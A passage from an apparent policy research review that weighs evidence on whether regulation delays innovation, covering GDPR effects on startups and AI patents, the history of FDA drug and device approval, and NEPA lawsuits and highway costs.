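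The study measures the law's effect from 2011, when the EU's data protection supervisor set out a comprehensive reform, on the reasoning that inventors adapt when they hear of a policy rather than when it takes effect. That is five years before the GDPR was adopted and seven before it applied. The deep-learning boom also came after 2011, and AI patenting grew quickly and very unevenly between countries during it. A country-level comparison that starts in 2011 will therefore include the effects of anything else that made Europe gain less from the boom, such as weaker funding or a smaller technology industry. The result is consistent with a negative effect of the law but is not strong evidence for one.

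Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, sorted AI patents from 57 countries by how much data the method needs, and compared applicants that depend more on European markets with those that depend less. Deep learning, the approach behind today's chatbots, is data-intensive. Methods based on written rules or computer-generated data need less real data. After the GDPR, applicants more dependent on European markets moved from data-intensive methods towards data-saving ones. Martin and von Grafenstein report 1.6 percent more data-saving patents, 1.5 percent fewer data-intensive ones, and a 1.1 percent fall in total EU AI patenting after 2018. These shifts are small, but the data stop in 2021, before the growth of generative AI. A small push away from deep learning may have done more harm since then, but nobody has measured it.

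One small study finds the opposite. Among 11 large American financial companies, Cao and Kretschmer (2025) found that those with more business in Europe had invested more in machine learning five years after the GDPR began to apply. They argue that the law forced these companies to put their data in order, which AI needs anyway. The result is weak evidence about European startups, because the sample is small and the companies in it are all rich and able to use looser American rules at home.

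None of these papers studies AI startups separately. The investment studies come closest, but in the earlier version of the transatlantic paper, Jia and colleagues put AI in a "data-related" group that also included apps, social media, e-commerce and location services, and made up about a third of European deals. Patent data cover large companies and universities better than young firms, many of which never file a patent. The claim that the GDPR held back Europe's AI startups in particular is therefore an inference from studies of broader groups. The inference is reasonable, since young and data-heavy companies lost the most deals, but the investment data all end in 2019.

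### Two assessments from 2026

Two reviews of the law's overall effect came out within six months of each other and reached opposite conclusions. One, by Martin and von Grafenstein, had the working title "Much Ado about Little?" because they expected modest effects at most. They found serious flaws in the app, cloud and trial-location studies but still concluded that the GDPR does significant harm to innovation, because different kinds of evidence agreed. Venture investment, new-to-market products and AI patenting all moved the same way, and large shares of German firms say in surveys that the law stopped projects. They admit that the measured effects are mostly small and that few of the data go beyond 2021.

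Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation*, analysed 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office and found no fall in European patenting after the GDPR, the EU's climate package or its AI Act. They attribute only about 2 percent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to regulation. They attribute most of the rest to Europe's mix of industries, fragmented capital markets and lower public spending on research.

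Much of the disagreement comes from what each pair counts. For the GDPR, Tomić and Dragičević count patents in computer security and cryptography, because privacy technology falls mainly into those classes. A privacy law creates demand for these inventions. If it also discouraged startups from building health apps or advertising tools, patent counts in those two classes would not show it. Counts of funding deals might, because startups in every field need money and not all of them file patents.

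The studies' conclusions also depend on whether they compare Europe with its own past or with the United States. European privacy patents rose 22.6 percent between 2015–17 and 2019–22, but American ones rose 47.4 percent, so European invention grew but fell behind. Research spending followed the same pattern, rising from 1.98 to 2.19 percent of GDP in the EU around the time of the GDPR and from 2.78 to 3.41 percent in the United States. Tomić and Dragičević point out that the spending gap had been widening steadily since 2005 and did not widen faster in 2018, which is a good argument against blaming the GDPR for it.

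The patent result reverses when the count is limited to patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three countries, a filter meant to capture quality. Among these, Europe's privacy patents grew 70.9 percent and America's 44.2 percent. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the law removed low-value filings and left the good ones. But the filter is a rough measure of quality because it favors Europe. A team from Lyon, Geneva and Turin passes it, for example, while a team from Boston, Austin and Seattle does not. This bias raises the level of Europe's count more than its growth, so it doesn't refute the result.

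The 2 percent figure comes from a statistical breakdown of research spending in 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 and has little to do with the GDPR. It measures regulation with an OECD index of product-market rules, which are mainly about competition, and the GDPR applied for fewer than six of those 19 years. The margin of error runs from minus 4 to plus 9.7 percent, and the shares for all six factors add up to more than 150 percent because the factors overlap. The breakdown is reasonable evidence that heavy market regulation in general does not explain most of Europe's lag, but it cannot show how the GDPR affected data companies.

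Tomić and Dragičević did test the GDPR itself in another way, by building a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of other countries that followed the EU's path before the law. The best match was 70 percent United States and 30 percent Japan. After 2018, the real EU's privacy-technology share ended 4.6 percentage points below that of the synthetic EU. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, they repeated the exercise for each of the 11 other countries in the pool as if it had passed the law. The EU's gap ranked third of 12, which gives a probability of 0.25, and they rightly call this inconclusive. But with 12 cases, even the largest gap would have given a probability of 1 in 12, or about 0.08, so the test could never have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. Its failure to find a significant effect is therefore weak evidence that there was none. One of their checks also suggests that European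 and American privacy patents were already moving apart before 2018, which undermines the comparison as evidence either for or against an effect.

Given these differences, the two assessments are compatible. European invention did not collapse after the GDPR, and in total it may not have shrunk at all. But investment in young data companies grew more slowly than it would have without the law, and some inventors changed what they worked on. Martin and von Grafenstein have the better case on the narrower question of whether the law held back new companies and products, because they looked at deals and products.

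### Spillovers, funding cycles and deals that moved

The investment studies are the strongest of the group, so it matters whether something other than the law could produce their results. The Brussels Effect, which spreads some of the GDPR's costs to American companies, would make the measured loss too small. A less familiar spillover made Europe's shortfall look larger. The law created a market for compliance software, in which several companies reached valuations above a billion dollars. Martin and von Grafenstein note that American firms dominate this market. Investment in those firms raised the American total used as the benchmark. Europe gained some of this business too, as investment in European startups working on privacy and security rose by half after the law, according to IAPP's *Academic report*, a news item from the association of privacy professionals. No study has measured the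 net effect of the two spillovers.

Funding cycles are a bigger problem for these comparisons. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (NBER, 2025) charts monthly deals from 2014 to 2020. European investors went from about 300 deals a month in European ventures to about 100, but also from about 500 to 360 in American ventures. The GDPR gave them little reason to cut their American deals, so they were probably retreating for other reasons as well. American investors' deals at home rose from about 200 to 350 a month. Jia and colleagues found that deals in the two regions had moved together before April 2016, but that check would not detect an American boom that began two years later.

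The triple difference in the current version deals with part of this problem by cancelling out any boom shared by all American industries. It cannot distinguish a boom in American data industries from a loss in European ones, so the American AI boom is a problem here, as it was for the cloud study. Some of the 19.2 percent may therefore reflect American enthusiasm for AI. The AI boom is unlikely to account for the whole estimate, because the data end in 2019, when the boom was much smaller than it later became.

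Investors may also have postponed deals instead of cancelling them. If they were only waiting for the rules to settle, the postponed deals should have pushed later months above the normal level. In the earlier version, Jia and colleagues found that deals with American investors were down by up to 26 percent in the first ten months and still about 15 percent below the benchmark at the end of 2019. Investors adapted but did not catch up over those 19 months, so the missing deals were either lost or more than a year late.

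American investors who left Europe probably put some of the money into American startups, so the comparison would count each such deal twice. The effect is too small to matter much. Based on Jia and colleagues' averages, American investors led about 36 European deals a month, while American startups closed about 414. If a fifth of the 36 had moved to American startups, they would have added seven deals, or less than 2 percent, to the American total.

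### From missing output to months

All of these studies measure amounts, and converting a fall in an amount into a delay requires extra assumptions. The simplest is that output grows at a steady rate, so that the delay is the time growth takes to make up the shortfall. European demand for cloud services quadrupled in the four years from mid-2018, which is about 2.9 percent a month. At that rate, a firm using 15 percent less computing than it otherwise would needs between five and six months to reach the level it would otherwise already have had. A firm with 26 percent less storage needs about ten. These figures assume that Demirer and colleagues are right about the cause. They also combine a growth rate for the whole market with a shortfall among one provider's customers, so they illustrate the method better than they estimate the delay.

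The same calculation gives a very different result for AI patents. Tomić and Dragičević count about twice as many European patents in core AI in 2021 as the average for 2016–2020, so the number doubled in roughly three years. At that rate, the 1.1 percent fall in EU AI patenting amounts to a delay of two to three weeks. A small percentage loss means a very short delay in a field that grows this fast, and a large one could mean a shorter delay than the same loss in a slow field. However, patents vary greatly in value, and losing one important method might set a field back by a year while barely changing the count.

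Funding deals can't be converted this way, because they rise and fall with the market instead of growing steadily. A 26.1 percent shortfall over the 11 months from June 2018 to April 2019 equals nearly three months' worth of deals, but that would be a three-month delay only if every startup had eventually got its money.

To measure the delay, researchers would have to follow individual companies. Crunchbase and VentureXpert record when ventures were founded and when they raised money, so a researcher could measure how long all the ventures founded in a given year took to raise a first round, and compare Europe with the United States before and after 2018. Companies that never raised money would have to stay in the sample, as in the survival analysis that CEQ recommends for environmental reviews. The study would also need to link funding to product launches, since a company funded five months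 late may launch five months late or may hire faster and catch up.

Clinical trials offer the best chance of measuring the delay in months, because public registries record when each trial starts and finishes. Kang and Kao found that trials under the GDPR took longer and that companies were less likely to complete them, according to UCLA Anderson Review, which doesn't give the number of months. That number would still leave out trials that companies never began. To account for those, a researcher would have to find out whether another company later tested the same drug.

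## What happened when medical approval was made stricter, faster or easier

Since 1962 the United States has made approval of medical products stricter, then faster and, for some devices, easier. Researchers can compare development before and after each change. They also have dated records for medicines, which most of the GDPR studies lacked.

### The 1962 law and the missing drugs

Before 1962 a drug company had to show the FDA only that a new medicine was safe, and it could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. Then thalidomide, which pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused birth defects in many children. Congress responded by requiring proof of effectiveness as well as safety, giving the FDA control over human trials and ending automatic approval. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, count 233 new chemical entities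 (compounds never sold before) on the US market in 1957–61, 93 in 1962–66 and 76 in 1967–71. The FDA's average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known estimate of how much of this fall the law caused. He built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market, using prescriptions and spending on doctors between 1948 and 1962, and projected it forward. Companies introduced about 42 new compounds a year before the law and about 16 a year afterwards, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law. He also concluded that consumers lost far more from the missing drugs than they gained from keeping useless ones off the market, as Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues (2019) recount in *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D*.

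Grabowski and colleagues object that the model covers only demand, so anything else that made drugs harder to develop after 1962 counts as an effect of the law. Thalidomide alone would have made companies and doctors more cautious, and the economist Stanley Lebergott thought new drugs would have become rarer even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". The FDA commissioner argued that chemists had already made the easy discoveries, and pointed out that new drugs were also becoming rarer in Britain, France and Germany.

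The evidence does not support the FDA's earlier defence that the law had removed only weak drugs. Peltzman used ratings from hospitals, state welfare panels and the American Medical Association, and found that fewer than a tenth of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. Sales figures do not support the defence either. New drugs' share of the market fell from 20 percent to 5.5 percent between 1957–61 and 1967–71. If the law had removed only weak drugs, the remaining new drugs should have sold unusually well on average, but average sales per new drug rose by 83 percent while the whole market more than doubled.

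Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a control to separate the law's effect from the other causes. British companies worked with the same science and had experienced the thalidomide disaster more directly. Britain began reviewing new drugs for safety before sale in 1963 but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research, with 1966–70 set to 100.

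| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

Research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States over the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, so roughly a twofold fall was specific to the United States. The last row supports the reading that effectiveness rules contributed to this extra fall, because British productivity dropped faster than American once Britain had brought in its own rule.

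Grabowski and colleagues assumed in their regressions that none of Britain's decline up to 1970 came from regulation. This favours the FDA, because Britain had tightened its rules in 1963 and British companies also had to meet American requirements to sell in the United States. Grabowski and colleagues still found that the amendments had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. The exact multiple is uncertain because the British series has only two years before 1962, but Peltzman's claim that the law explains everything and the FDA's claim that it explains nothing both look too strong.

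### How long Americans waited

*Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) found that nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States between 1962 and 1971. People called this gap the "drug lag". Time's *The Drug Lag* reported that of 180 new drugs in the two countries, 21 were available only in the United States and the FDA had not authorised 77 others. The FDA's commissioner conceded the lag but denied that American patients had missed any significant breakthrough.

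A later update, *The drug lag* (1989), covers 1977 to 1987. Of the drugs that reached both countries, 114 reached Britain first, by an average of 60.7 months, and 41 reached the United States first, by an average of 28.9 months. The overall lag was 1.9 years in both 1978–82 and 1983–87, even though both countries by then required proof of effectiveness.

The delay also varied by field, from 0.8 years for drugs against infections to 5.1 years for respiratory drugs. The same statute applied to all of them, so the difference must come from something narrower, such as how much evidence each FDA division wanted or how companies ranked the American market. According to Grabowski and colleagues, the FDA historically would not accept foreign trials as proof. This probably did add time directly, because a company with good British data had to repeat the work in America.

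The lag later reversed. Before 1992 about 8 percent of new drugs reached the American market first, and by the early 2000s about half did. In 2025 the FDA approved 32 of its 46 novel drugs before any other country. *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* covers cancer drugs that both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency licensed between 2010 and 2019. Companies applied to the FDA a median of 20 days earlier, but approval took a median of 200 days in the United States and 426 in Europe, so most of Europe's delay came from longer reviews. The United States moved ahead without dropping its effectiveness requirement, which suggests that much of the old lag came from how the FDA handled applications rather than from the requirement itself.

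### Paying for more reviewers

The FDA's present review targets stem from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992. For each application with clinical data, companies paid $100,000 in the first year and $573,500 by 2004. In 2002 the fees covered 47 percent of the cost of processing applications. Staff at the FDA's drug centre rose from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, according to *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007).

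Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, estimated how much time the law saved, using 662 drugs that companies submitted between late 1979 and 2002. They adjusted for type of disease, priority status and several other differences. Approval times were already falling by 1.7 percent a year before the law. They fell by a further 7.6 percent a year in its first five years and 3.6 percent a year in the next five.

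The average approval took 24.2 months in 1991 and 14.2 months in 2002. If the old trend had continued, it would have taken 20.4 months in 2002. On that assumption, the law accounts for 6.2 of the ten months saved, or 62 percent. Nobody can check the assumption, but without the law's fees and deadlines it would be hard to explain why the yearly fall in approval times jumped from 1.7 percent to over 9 percent.

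Almost all of the gain came by 1997. Berndt and colleagues suggest that the FDA made the easy improvements first.

The law's targets apply to the FDA's first answer, which may be a refusal or a request for more data, so the FDA could meet them without approving a drug within a year. Only 14 percent of standard drugs were approved within 12 months in the law's first five years, and 20 percent in the next five. The slowest tenth took 42 months or more in the first period and 36 or more in the second. Extra reviewers can speed up only the review, and the law did not noticeably shorten the clinical trials before the application, which typically take two to four times as long.

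According to Chorniy and colleagues, Tomas Philipson and his co-authors estimated that those few months were still worth $14 billion to $31 billion, of which consumers got $7 billion to $20 billion. Philipson's team projected each drug's sales over its life and valued the gain from starting those sales earlier. Their highest estimate of the harm from unsafe drugs was much smaller. They left out any new research that faster approval might have encouraged, so the benefit could be larger.

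The same law introduced both the extra money and the deadlines, so their effects are hard to separate. Chorniy and colleagues cite work by the economist Mary Olson that attributes a substantial part of the speed-up to the extra resources. But the deadlines mattered too. Carpenter and colleagues estimated the chance, in each month of a review, that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved, and found that under the new law approvals piled up just before the target date. This is probably because a drug that has missed its date can no longer help the agency meet its 90 percent goal, so reviewers have less reason to hurry.

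### Safety problems in drugs approved near a deadline

FDA staff who hurry to meet a deadline set by Congress may miss safety problems. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, which covered 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Of the 97 drugs approved within two months of a deadline, 14 percent later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the other 216. Severe problems were those that led to withdrawal from the market or a "black box", the FDA's strongest warning label. The near-deadline group included the painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks, and the diabetes drug Rezulin, which damaged the liver.

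The FDA found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted that he and his co-authors had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said that the agency's records had missed some as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs (about 13) and 5 percent of 226 others (about 11) had black-box warnings. The corrections added four or five drugs to the comparison group's count and cut the gap from more than fourfold to threefold, so a few more changes could shrink it again.

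Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's drug chief, replied that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one, CTV News reported. Another objection is that the drugs still waiting near the deadline may be the difficult cases, because reviewers can approve straightforward ones early. Difficult drugs would have more problems however long the review took. The 2007 paper partly answers this, because it found that near-deadline drugs also fared differently from drugs approved after the deadline, which should be at least as difficult. But a late approval has often followed a second round, which gave the company time to fix a fault, so the two groups still aren't quite comparable.

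Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, 2011) studied more years and again found more safety problems in drugs approved close to the review deadline. Based on data from the FDA's advisory committees, they suspected that the problems arose in the last stage of review, when staff settle the label and the plan for managing risks. In *Time Enough for Safety*, the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and two co-authors disputed the analysis.

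Other researchers compared drugs from before and after 1992 and mostly found no harm. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant change in the rate of black-box warnings, and several studies found no significant change in withdrawals, though Olson linked faster reviews to more reports of adverse reactions. These findings can be consistent with Carpenter's. The 1992 law added reviewers, which should have improved reviews, and deadlines, which may have made some worse. The two effects could cancel out on average. Psychiatric Times quoted Carpenter and his co-authors as recommending "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines".

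### Projects that companies avoid

A long review can also discourage companies from starting new drug projects. Chorniy and colleagues compared the 171 drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2005 with the 4,621 drug projects under way in 2006, disease by disease. For diseases where past reviews had taken three months longer, companies had on average one fewer drug in development.

This is a large association. The projects fell into 721 categories before the researchers matched them to approved drugs, with an average of six or seven projects in each, so one drug is about 15 percent of the average. Three months is about a fifth of the 14.2-month average that Berndt and colleagues give for 2002. An earlier study by John Vernon and co-authors, which Chorniy and colleagues describe, found a much weaker response, with seven large companies raising research spending by 0.9 to 1.7 percent when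 approval times fell by 10 percent. At that rate, the 30 percent cut in approval times that Berndt and colleagues credit to the 1992 law would have raised spending by 3 to 5 percent.

Part of the gap may reflect companies moving money from diseases with slow reviews to diseases with fast ones, which changes the count in each category but not the total. Another part probably reflects the difficulty of treating some diseases rather than review time, since companies have few candidates for these diseases and the FDA needs longer to judge them. Chorniy and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting the pages in each drug's review documents, but page count is a crude measure of scientific difficulty. Vernon's estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only nine yearly observations.

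The evidence a company must gather before it applies for approval probably deters more projects than the review does. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams studied cancer trials. A patent usually starts running before the trials do, so every extra year of testing means a year less of protected sales. If the FDA wants proof that a drug prolongs life, trials take longest in patients who would live for many years anyway. Across all types of cancer, companies and other sponsors had run roughly 12,000 trials in patients whose cancer had spread, but only about 6,000 in patients whose cancer had not spread, who usually live much longer. Companies invest more in blood cancers than survival times would predict, which supports this explanation because the FDA has long accepted early signs such as blood-cell counts for these diseases.

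High-risk medical devices take longer to approve when the regulator has no experience with that kind of device. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compared the first device of each kind with those that followed. The first spent 34 percent (7.2 months) longer in approval, which implies about 28 months instead of 21. Technical novelty explained little of the difference. Approval times fell substantially once the FDA published objective guidelines on what it expected, so much of the delay came from uncertainty about what evidence it would accept. Small companies were less likely to go first. Any new testing regime for frontier AI would also start without settled standards, so its first few models would be in the same position as the first devices.

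The FDA sometimes makes approval easier by moving a type of medical device from its highest-risk class into a lower one, where the maker can usually show that a product is similar to one already on sale instead of running new trials. Parker Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared these types with similar ones that were not moved. After the change, companies patented more and better inventions, new firms entered the market, and prices fell for the procedures that used the devices. Small and inexperienced firms responded most. Serious injuries and deaths from faulty devices did not measurably rise.

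The comparison with devices the FDA did not move makes this some of the best evidence that approval requirements reduce invention. It probably doesn't apply to unfamiliar products, because the FDA moves a device only after years of experience have shown how it fails. Lighter rules can also discourage invention. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that a 2017 reform for generic drugs, which are copies of existing medicines, brought in more manufacturers and lowered prices. Its model implies that this weakened the incentive to invent new drugs, although consumers gained more than they lost.

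### The COVID-19 vaccines and the priority vouchers

The COVID-19 vaccines are the clearest example of how overlapping the stages of development can save time. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence around 11 January 2020, and the FDA authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine for emergency use eleven months later, on 11 December. The human trials still largely ran in sequence. Pfizer and BioNTech gave the first volunteers a dose in April, used the early results to choose between candidate vaccines, and began their large trial on 27 July. They then had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus, a step that more money could not remove.

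Other steps overlapped. Companies built up production during the trials, with governments carrying much of the financial risk, so factories had doses ready when the results came in. The FDA wanted a median of two months of safety data after the second dose, and most of that time passed while the trial was still counting infections. Pfizer announced its first efficacy result on 9 November and applied on 20 November, so collecting the rest of the safety data and preparing the application took at most 11 days after that result.

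The FDA's emergency review of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine took 21 days, about 6 percent of the whole timeline, and its review of Moderna's took 18. Both companies had already been sending data in instalments, so some of the review happened before the official start. Emergency authorisation also has a lower standard than full approval. When Pfizer finished its full application in May 2021, the FDA approved it after 97 days, compared with the eight months it allows for a priority review of a new ingredient. Reviewers can work this fast when an agency puts one product ahead of nearly everything else, but that doesn't mean the FDA could review every application that quickly. *Peltzman Revisited* describes the net benefits of the faster approval as unprecedented.

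With the national priority vouchers it introduced in 2025, the FDA is trying to repeat some of this in ordinary times, aiming to review applications in one or two months. The agency's specialists discuss each application together as a team instead of passing it between offices. The FDA also asks companies to send the manufacturing section and draft label at least 60 days before the rest. A two-month review could therefore involve four months of FDA work, all of which should be counted when comparing it with an ordinary review. Removing the wait between offices would save time, but moving work to before the official start would do so only if the company would otherwise have left those documents until last.

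The vouchers would not shorten clinical trials. The main part of the 1992 reform was hiring more reviewers, but the vouchers came in the same year as the agency's mass layoffs. If Carpenter is right that hurried staff cut corners on labels and risk plans, a one-month target is riskier than a ten-month one. Unless the FDA hires more reviewers, those it assigns to voucher drugs will have less time for other applications.

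## Lawsuits and project files in environmental review

After an agency finishes an environmental review, opponents of the project can sue, and a judge who finds the review inadequate can order the agency to do more work. CEQ's review times don't include most of this litigation and later work. To find out what delays projects, researchers have studied court records, highway accounts and individual project histories. They find that opponents take a large minority of major projects to court and usually lose. They disagree about whether reviews and lawsuits slow construction more than money, local politics and changes of plan do.

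### How often opponents sue

Historically, opponents have challenged fewer than 1 percent of the federal actions that NEPA covers, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of those actions are minor ones that agencies exclude from detailed review, so the figure is a poor guide to big projects. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, studied 355 projects that completed a full impact statement between 2010 and mid-2018. They searched legal databases for each project by name, looking for settlements and briefs as well as rulings. Opponents had sued over 100 of the projects, or 28 percent, and claimed a breach of NEPA in 89 of those cases. The rate varied widely between the larger groups of projects.

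| Type of project | Number | Opponents sued | Average review (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 22 | 64% | 2.4 |
| Pipelines | 18 | 56% | 2.1 |
| Light rail | 16 | 50% | 5.1 |
| Wind | 13 | 38% | 3.6 |
| Power lines | 42 | 31% | 3.8 |
| New highways | 31 | 26% | 9.6 |
| Highway improvements | 71 | 20% | 7.1 |
| Hydroelectric | 14 | 0% | 4.7 |

Most of these groups are so small that two or three lawsuits could change their ranking. Bennon and Wilson give 50 percent for pipelines in one place and 56 percent in another, a difference of one project. The solar figure covers only projects that needed a full federal statement, which few solar farms do, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of solar farms end up in court.

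### How much time a lawsuit adds

The highest estimate comes from *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, a study by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants to limit such suits. In the 387 appeals it covers, from 2013 to 2022, an average of 4.2 years passed between the publication of a review and the end of the appeal. The institute's later study, *The Procedural Hangover*, covers more than 1,400 cases in trial and appeal courts. The median project in that study spent one year and seven months in legal proceedings, and 7 percent spent more than six years.

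Most of the gap between 4.2 years and 19 months comes from the choice of cases and starting date. Eric Biber, a specialist in public lands law, argues in Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA* that cases that reach appeal last longer than those that end in the trial court. Agencies reported about 115 NEPA suits a year between 2001 and 2013, and the Breakthrough Institute counted about 39 appeals a year in the following decade. If the number of suits held steady, only about a third reached an appeal court. The 4.2 years also include the months before anyone sued, and they are a mean rather than a median.

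In *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (Legal Planet, 2025), Biber suggests that even the larger sample may overstate how long suits last. The legal database behind it lacks many suits that ended without a reported decision, and he thinks settled and unreported cases may well end sooner.

A lawsuit also doesn't necessarily delay a project for as long as it lasts, because an agency can usually go ahead during a suit unless a judge orders it to stop. Judges issued about 32 injunctions a year in the period when agencies reported 115 suits. In the Breakthrough Institute's own leading example, the case lasted five years and nine months, but the injunction lasted 13 months. The case concerned the Smokey Project, a US Forest Service plan to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of Californian forest to reduce the risk of wildfire. The Forest Service finished its review in 2012, and an environmental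 group sued in September 2013. In February 2017 the court found the review inadequate and halted the work until March 2018, and the group lost its appeal in June 2019. In 2020 a huge wildfire burned the whole site before the project had properly begun. The Forest Service may have held back for fear of losing, or something else may have kept it from starting, and the court dates don't show which.

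If opponents sue over 28 percent of large projects and each suit stops work for 19 months, lawsuits add roughly five months to the average project. Very long cases would raise the true average, and sponsors who keep working during a suit would lower it. The delay is also very uneven, since 72 percent of projects lose no time in court and a few lose many years.

Agencies win most of these cases. They won about 80 percent of the appeals in the Breakthrough Institute's first study, and in the larger sample only 26 percent of rulings found a legal flaw and ordered a remedy. The think tank concludes that the suits mainly delay projects. Biber replies that win rates are weak evidence of whether suits have merit, because both sides choose which cases to settle and which to fight. He is right about merit, but a suit the agency wins can still take years, so his objection doesn't reduce the estimate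 of lost time.

Bennon and Wilson found that sponsors were more likely to cancel a project if opponents had sued, even after accounting for the type of project. The lawsuits may have caused the cancellations, or unpopular projects may both attract lawsuits and lose their political and financial backing.

### The tripling of highway costs

Court records don't show what builders change to avoid lawsuits, but highway spending records can show some of those changes. *Infrastructure Costs* (Brooks and Liscow, 2023) found that US spending per new mile of interstate highway more than tripled, after inflation, from the 1960s to the 1980s. In 2016 dollars, a mile cost about $8.75 million between 1956 and 1969 and about $25 million by the 1980s, according to a companion chapter, *Can America Reduce Highway Spending?*

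Brooks and Liscow rule out several obvious explanations. Wages and the prices of materials hardly rose in real terms. The increase in cost also remains after adjusting for geographical features that affect it, so it can't be explained by builders leaving the most difficult routes until last. Rising incomes and house prices, by contrast, account statistically for about half of the increase. Brooks and Liscow suggest that residents gained more say over public works, which they call "citizen voice", and that richer residents used it to win more expensive roads. Bennon and Wilson, describing an earlier draft, report that the link between income and cost appeared only after 1970. By their account, new highways also began to have more bridges and other structures and to follow more winding routes at that time, as they would if builders were trying to spare neighbourhoods.

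The Century Freeway in Los Angeles shows how objections can raise costs. Opponents sued under NEPA and California's own environmental law, and a court halted the project in 1972, after the state had cleared a third of the land. The state settled in 1979 and agreed, among other things, to build housing expected to cost $300 million. The freeway opened in 1993 and cost about $2.2 billion, compared with an original budget of $500 million.

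The timing is consistent with an effect of NEPA, which became law on January 1, 1970, but also with other causes. Congress passed major laws on clean air, clean water and endangered species between 1970 and 1973, and protests against urban highways had begun in the 1960s. Construction also became less productive nationwide. Bennon and Wilson cite an estimate that value added per construction worker was 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970, which would raise the cost even of a road that nobody opposed. NEPA took effect in every state at once, so there is no unaffected group of states for a difference-in-differences comparison. The link with income doesn't isolate NEPA's effect either, since richer communities might have demanded quieter and better-hidden roads without the law.

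Costs also kept rising long after the legal change. Mehrotra, Turner and Uribe, in *Does the US have an infrastructure cost problem?*, found that the price of new interstate lanes more than doubled between 1984 and 2008. A single new law in 1970 cannot explain that increase unless its burden kept growing. Brooks and Liscow rightly call their own evidence for citizen voice "suggestive". Their evidence is also about cost, which can triple without delaying a road's opening.

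### Money, local politics and other permits

Many researchers think that environmental review causes only a small part of project delays. Major highways and transit lines typically take 10 to 15 years to plan and build, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Accelerating Highway and Transit Project Delivery*, and much of the delay is unrelated to federal review. Sponsors have to build local agreement, find the money, and deal with the residents, utilities and railways along the route. *The Role of the Environmental Review Process in Federally Funded Highway Projects* also attributes delays to state and local priorities, complexity and late design changes. When environmental rules delayed a highway, the cause was generally a law other than NEPA.

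The Center for Progressive Reform's *Permitting Reform and the Incidence of NEPA as a Source of "Delays"* draws the same conclusion from more than 40 studies and reports. The centre campaigns for stronger regulation, but its main figures come from other people's work. Officials attributed 68 to 84 percent of delays, depending on the agency, to causes outside the NEPA process. In more than ten years of Forest Service data, the two longer kinds of review took up about a fifth of projects' planned duration.

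Bennon and Wilson's data support part of this argument. By autumn 2022, at least four years after the final environmental impact statement, 47 percent of their projects were in operation, 24 percent were under construction, 16 percent were still in planning and 14 percent were dead. The projects still in planning had finished the main part of their federal review, so something else was holding most of them up, such as money, politics, a lawsuit or another permit.

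Such waits can also fall within a review and lengthen its recorded time. Suppose a state begins a highway review in January 2012 and finishes its studies in January 2015, but the legislature doesn't approve the money until January 2018. By then the traffic and wildlife data are out of date, and new studies take another year, so the agency signs its decision in January 2019. The recorded review time is seven years. But even without a review, the state could not have started building before January 2018, so the review delayed the road by one year.

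The same example can support critics of NEPA. If legislators held back the money because opponents were threatening to sue over the review, the law caused much of the three-year wait after all. Surveys that ask officials for the cause of a delay usually miss such connections. The Congressional Research Service lists "local opposition" as a cause separate from NEPA, although opponents get much of their bargaining power from the right to sue under it. The 68 to 84 percent also reflects how often officials named a cause, not how long the delay lasted, and one lawsuit may delay a project longer than several budget problems.

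Survey questions can also bias the answer in the other direction. In its survey of recent highway statements in 31 states, the Transportation Research Board asked officials to count as delay only the extra time caused by environmental hindrances, so an official whose project had waited two years for money had no reason to mention it.

The opposing case shows that not all of a review's length should count as delay, but it is much weaker evidence that NEPA causes almost no delay. The two Congressional Research Service reports date from 2011 and 2012 and cover highways and transit, where money is usually short. Privately financed power projects are less often short of money, and opponents sue over them more often.

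### Writing documents for a judge

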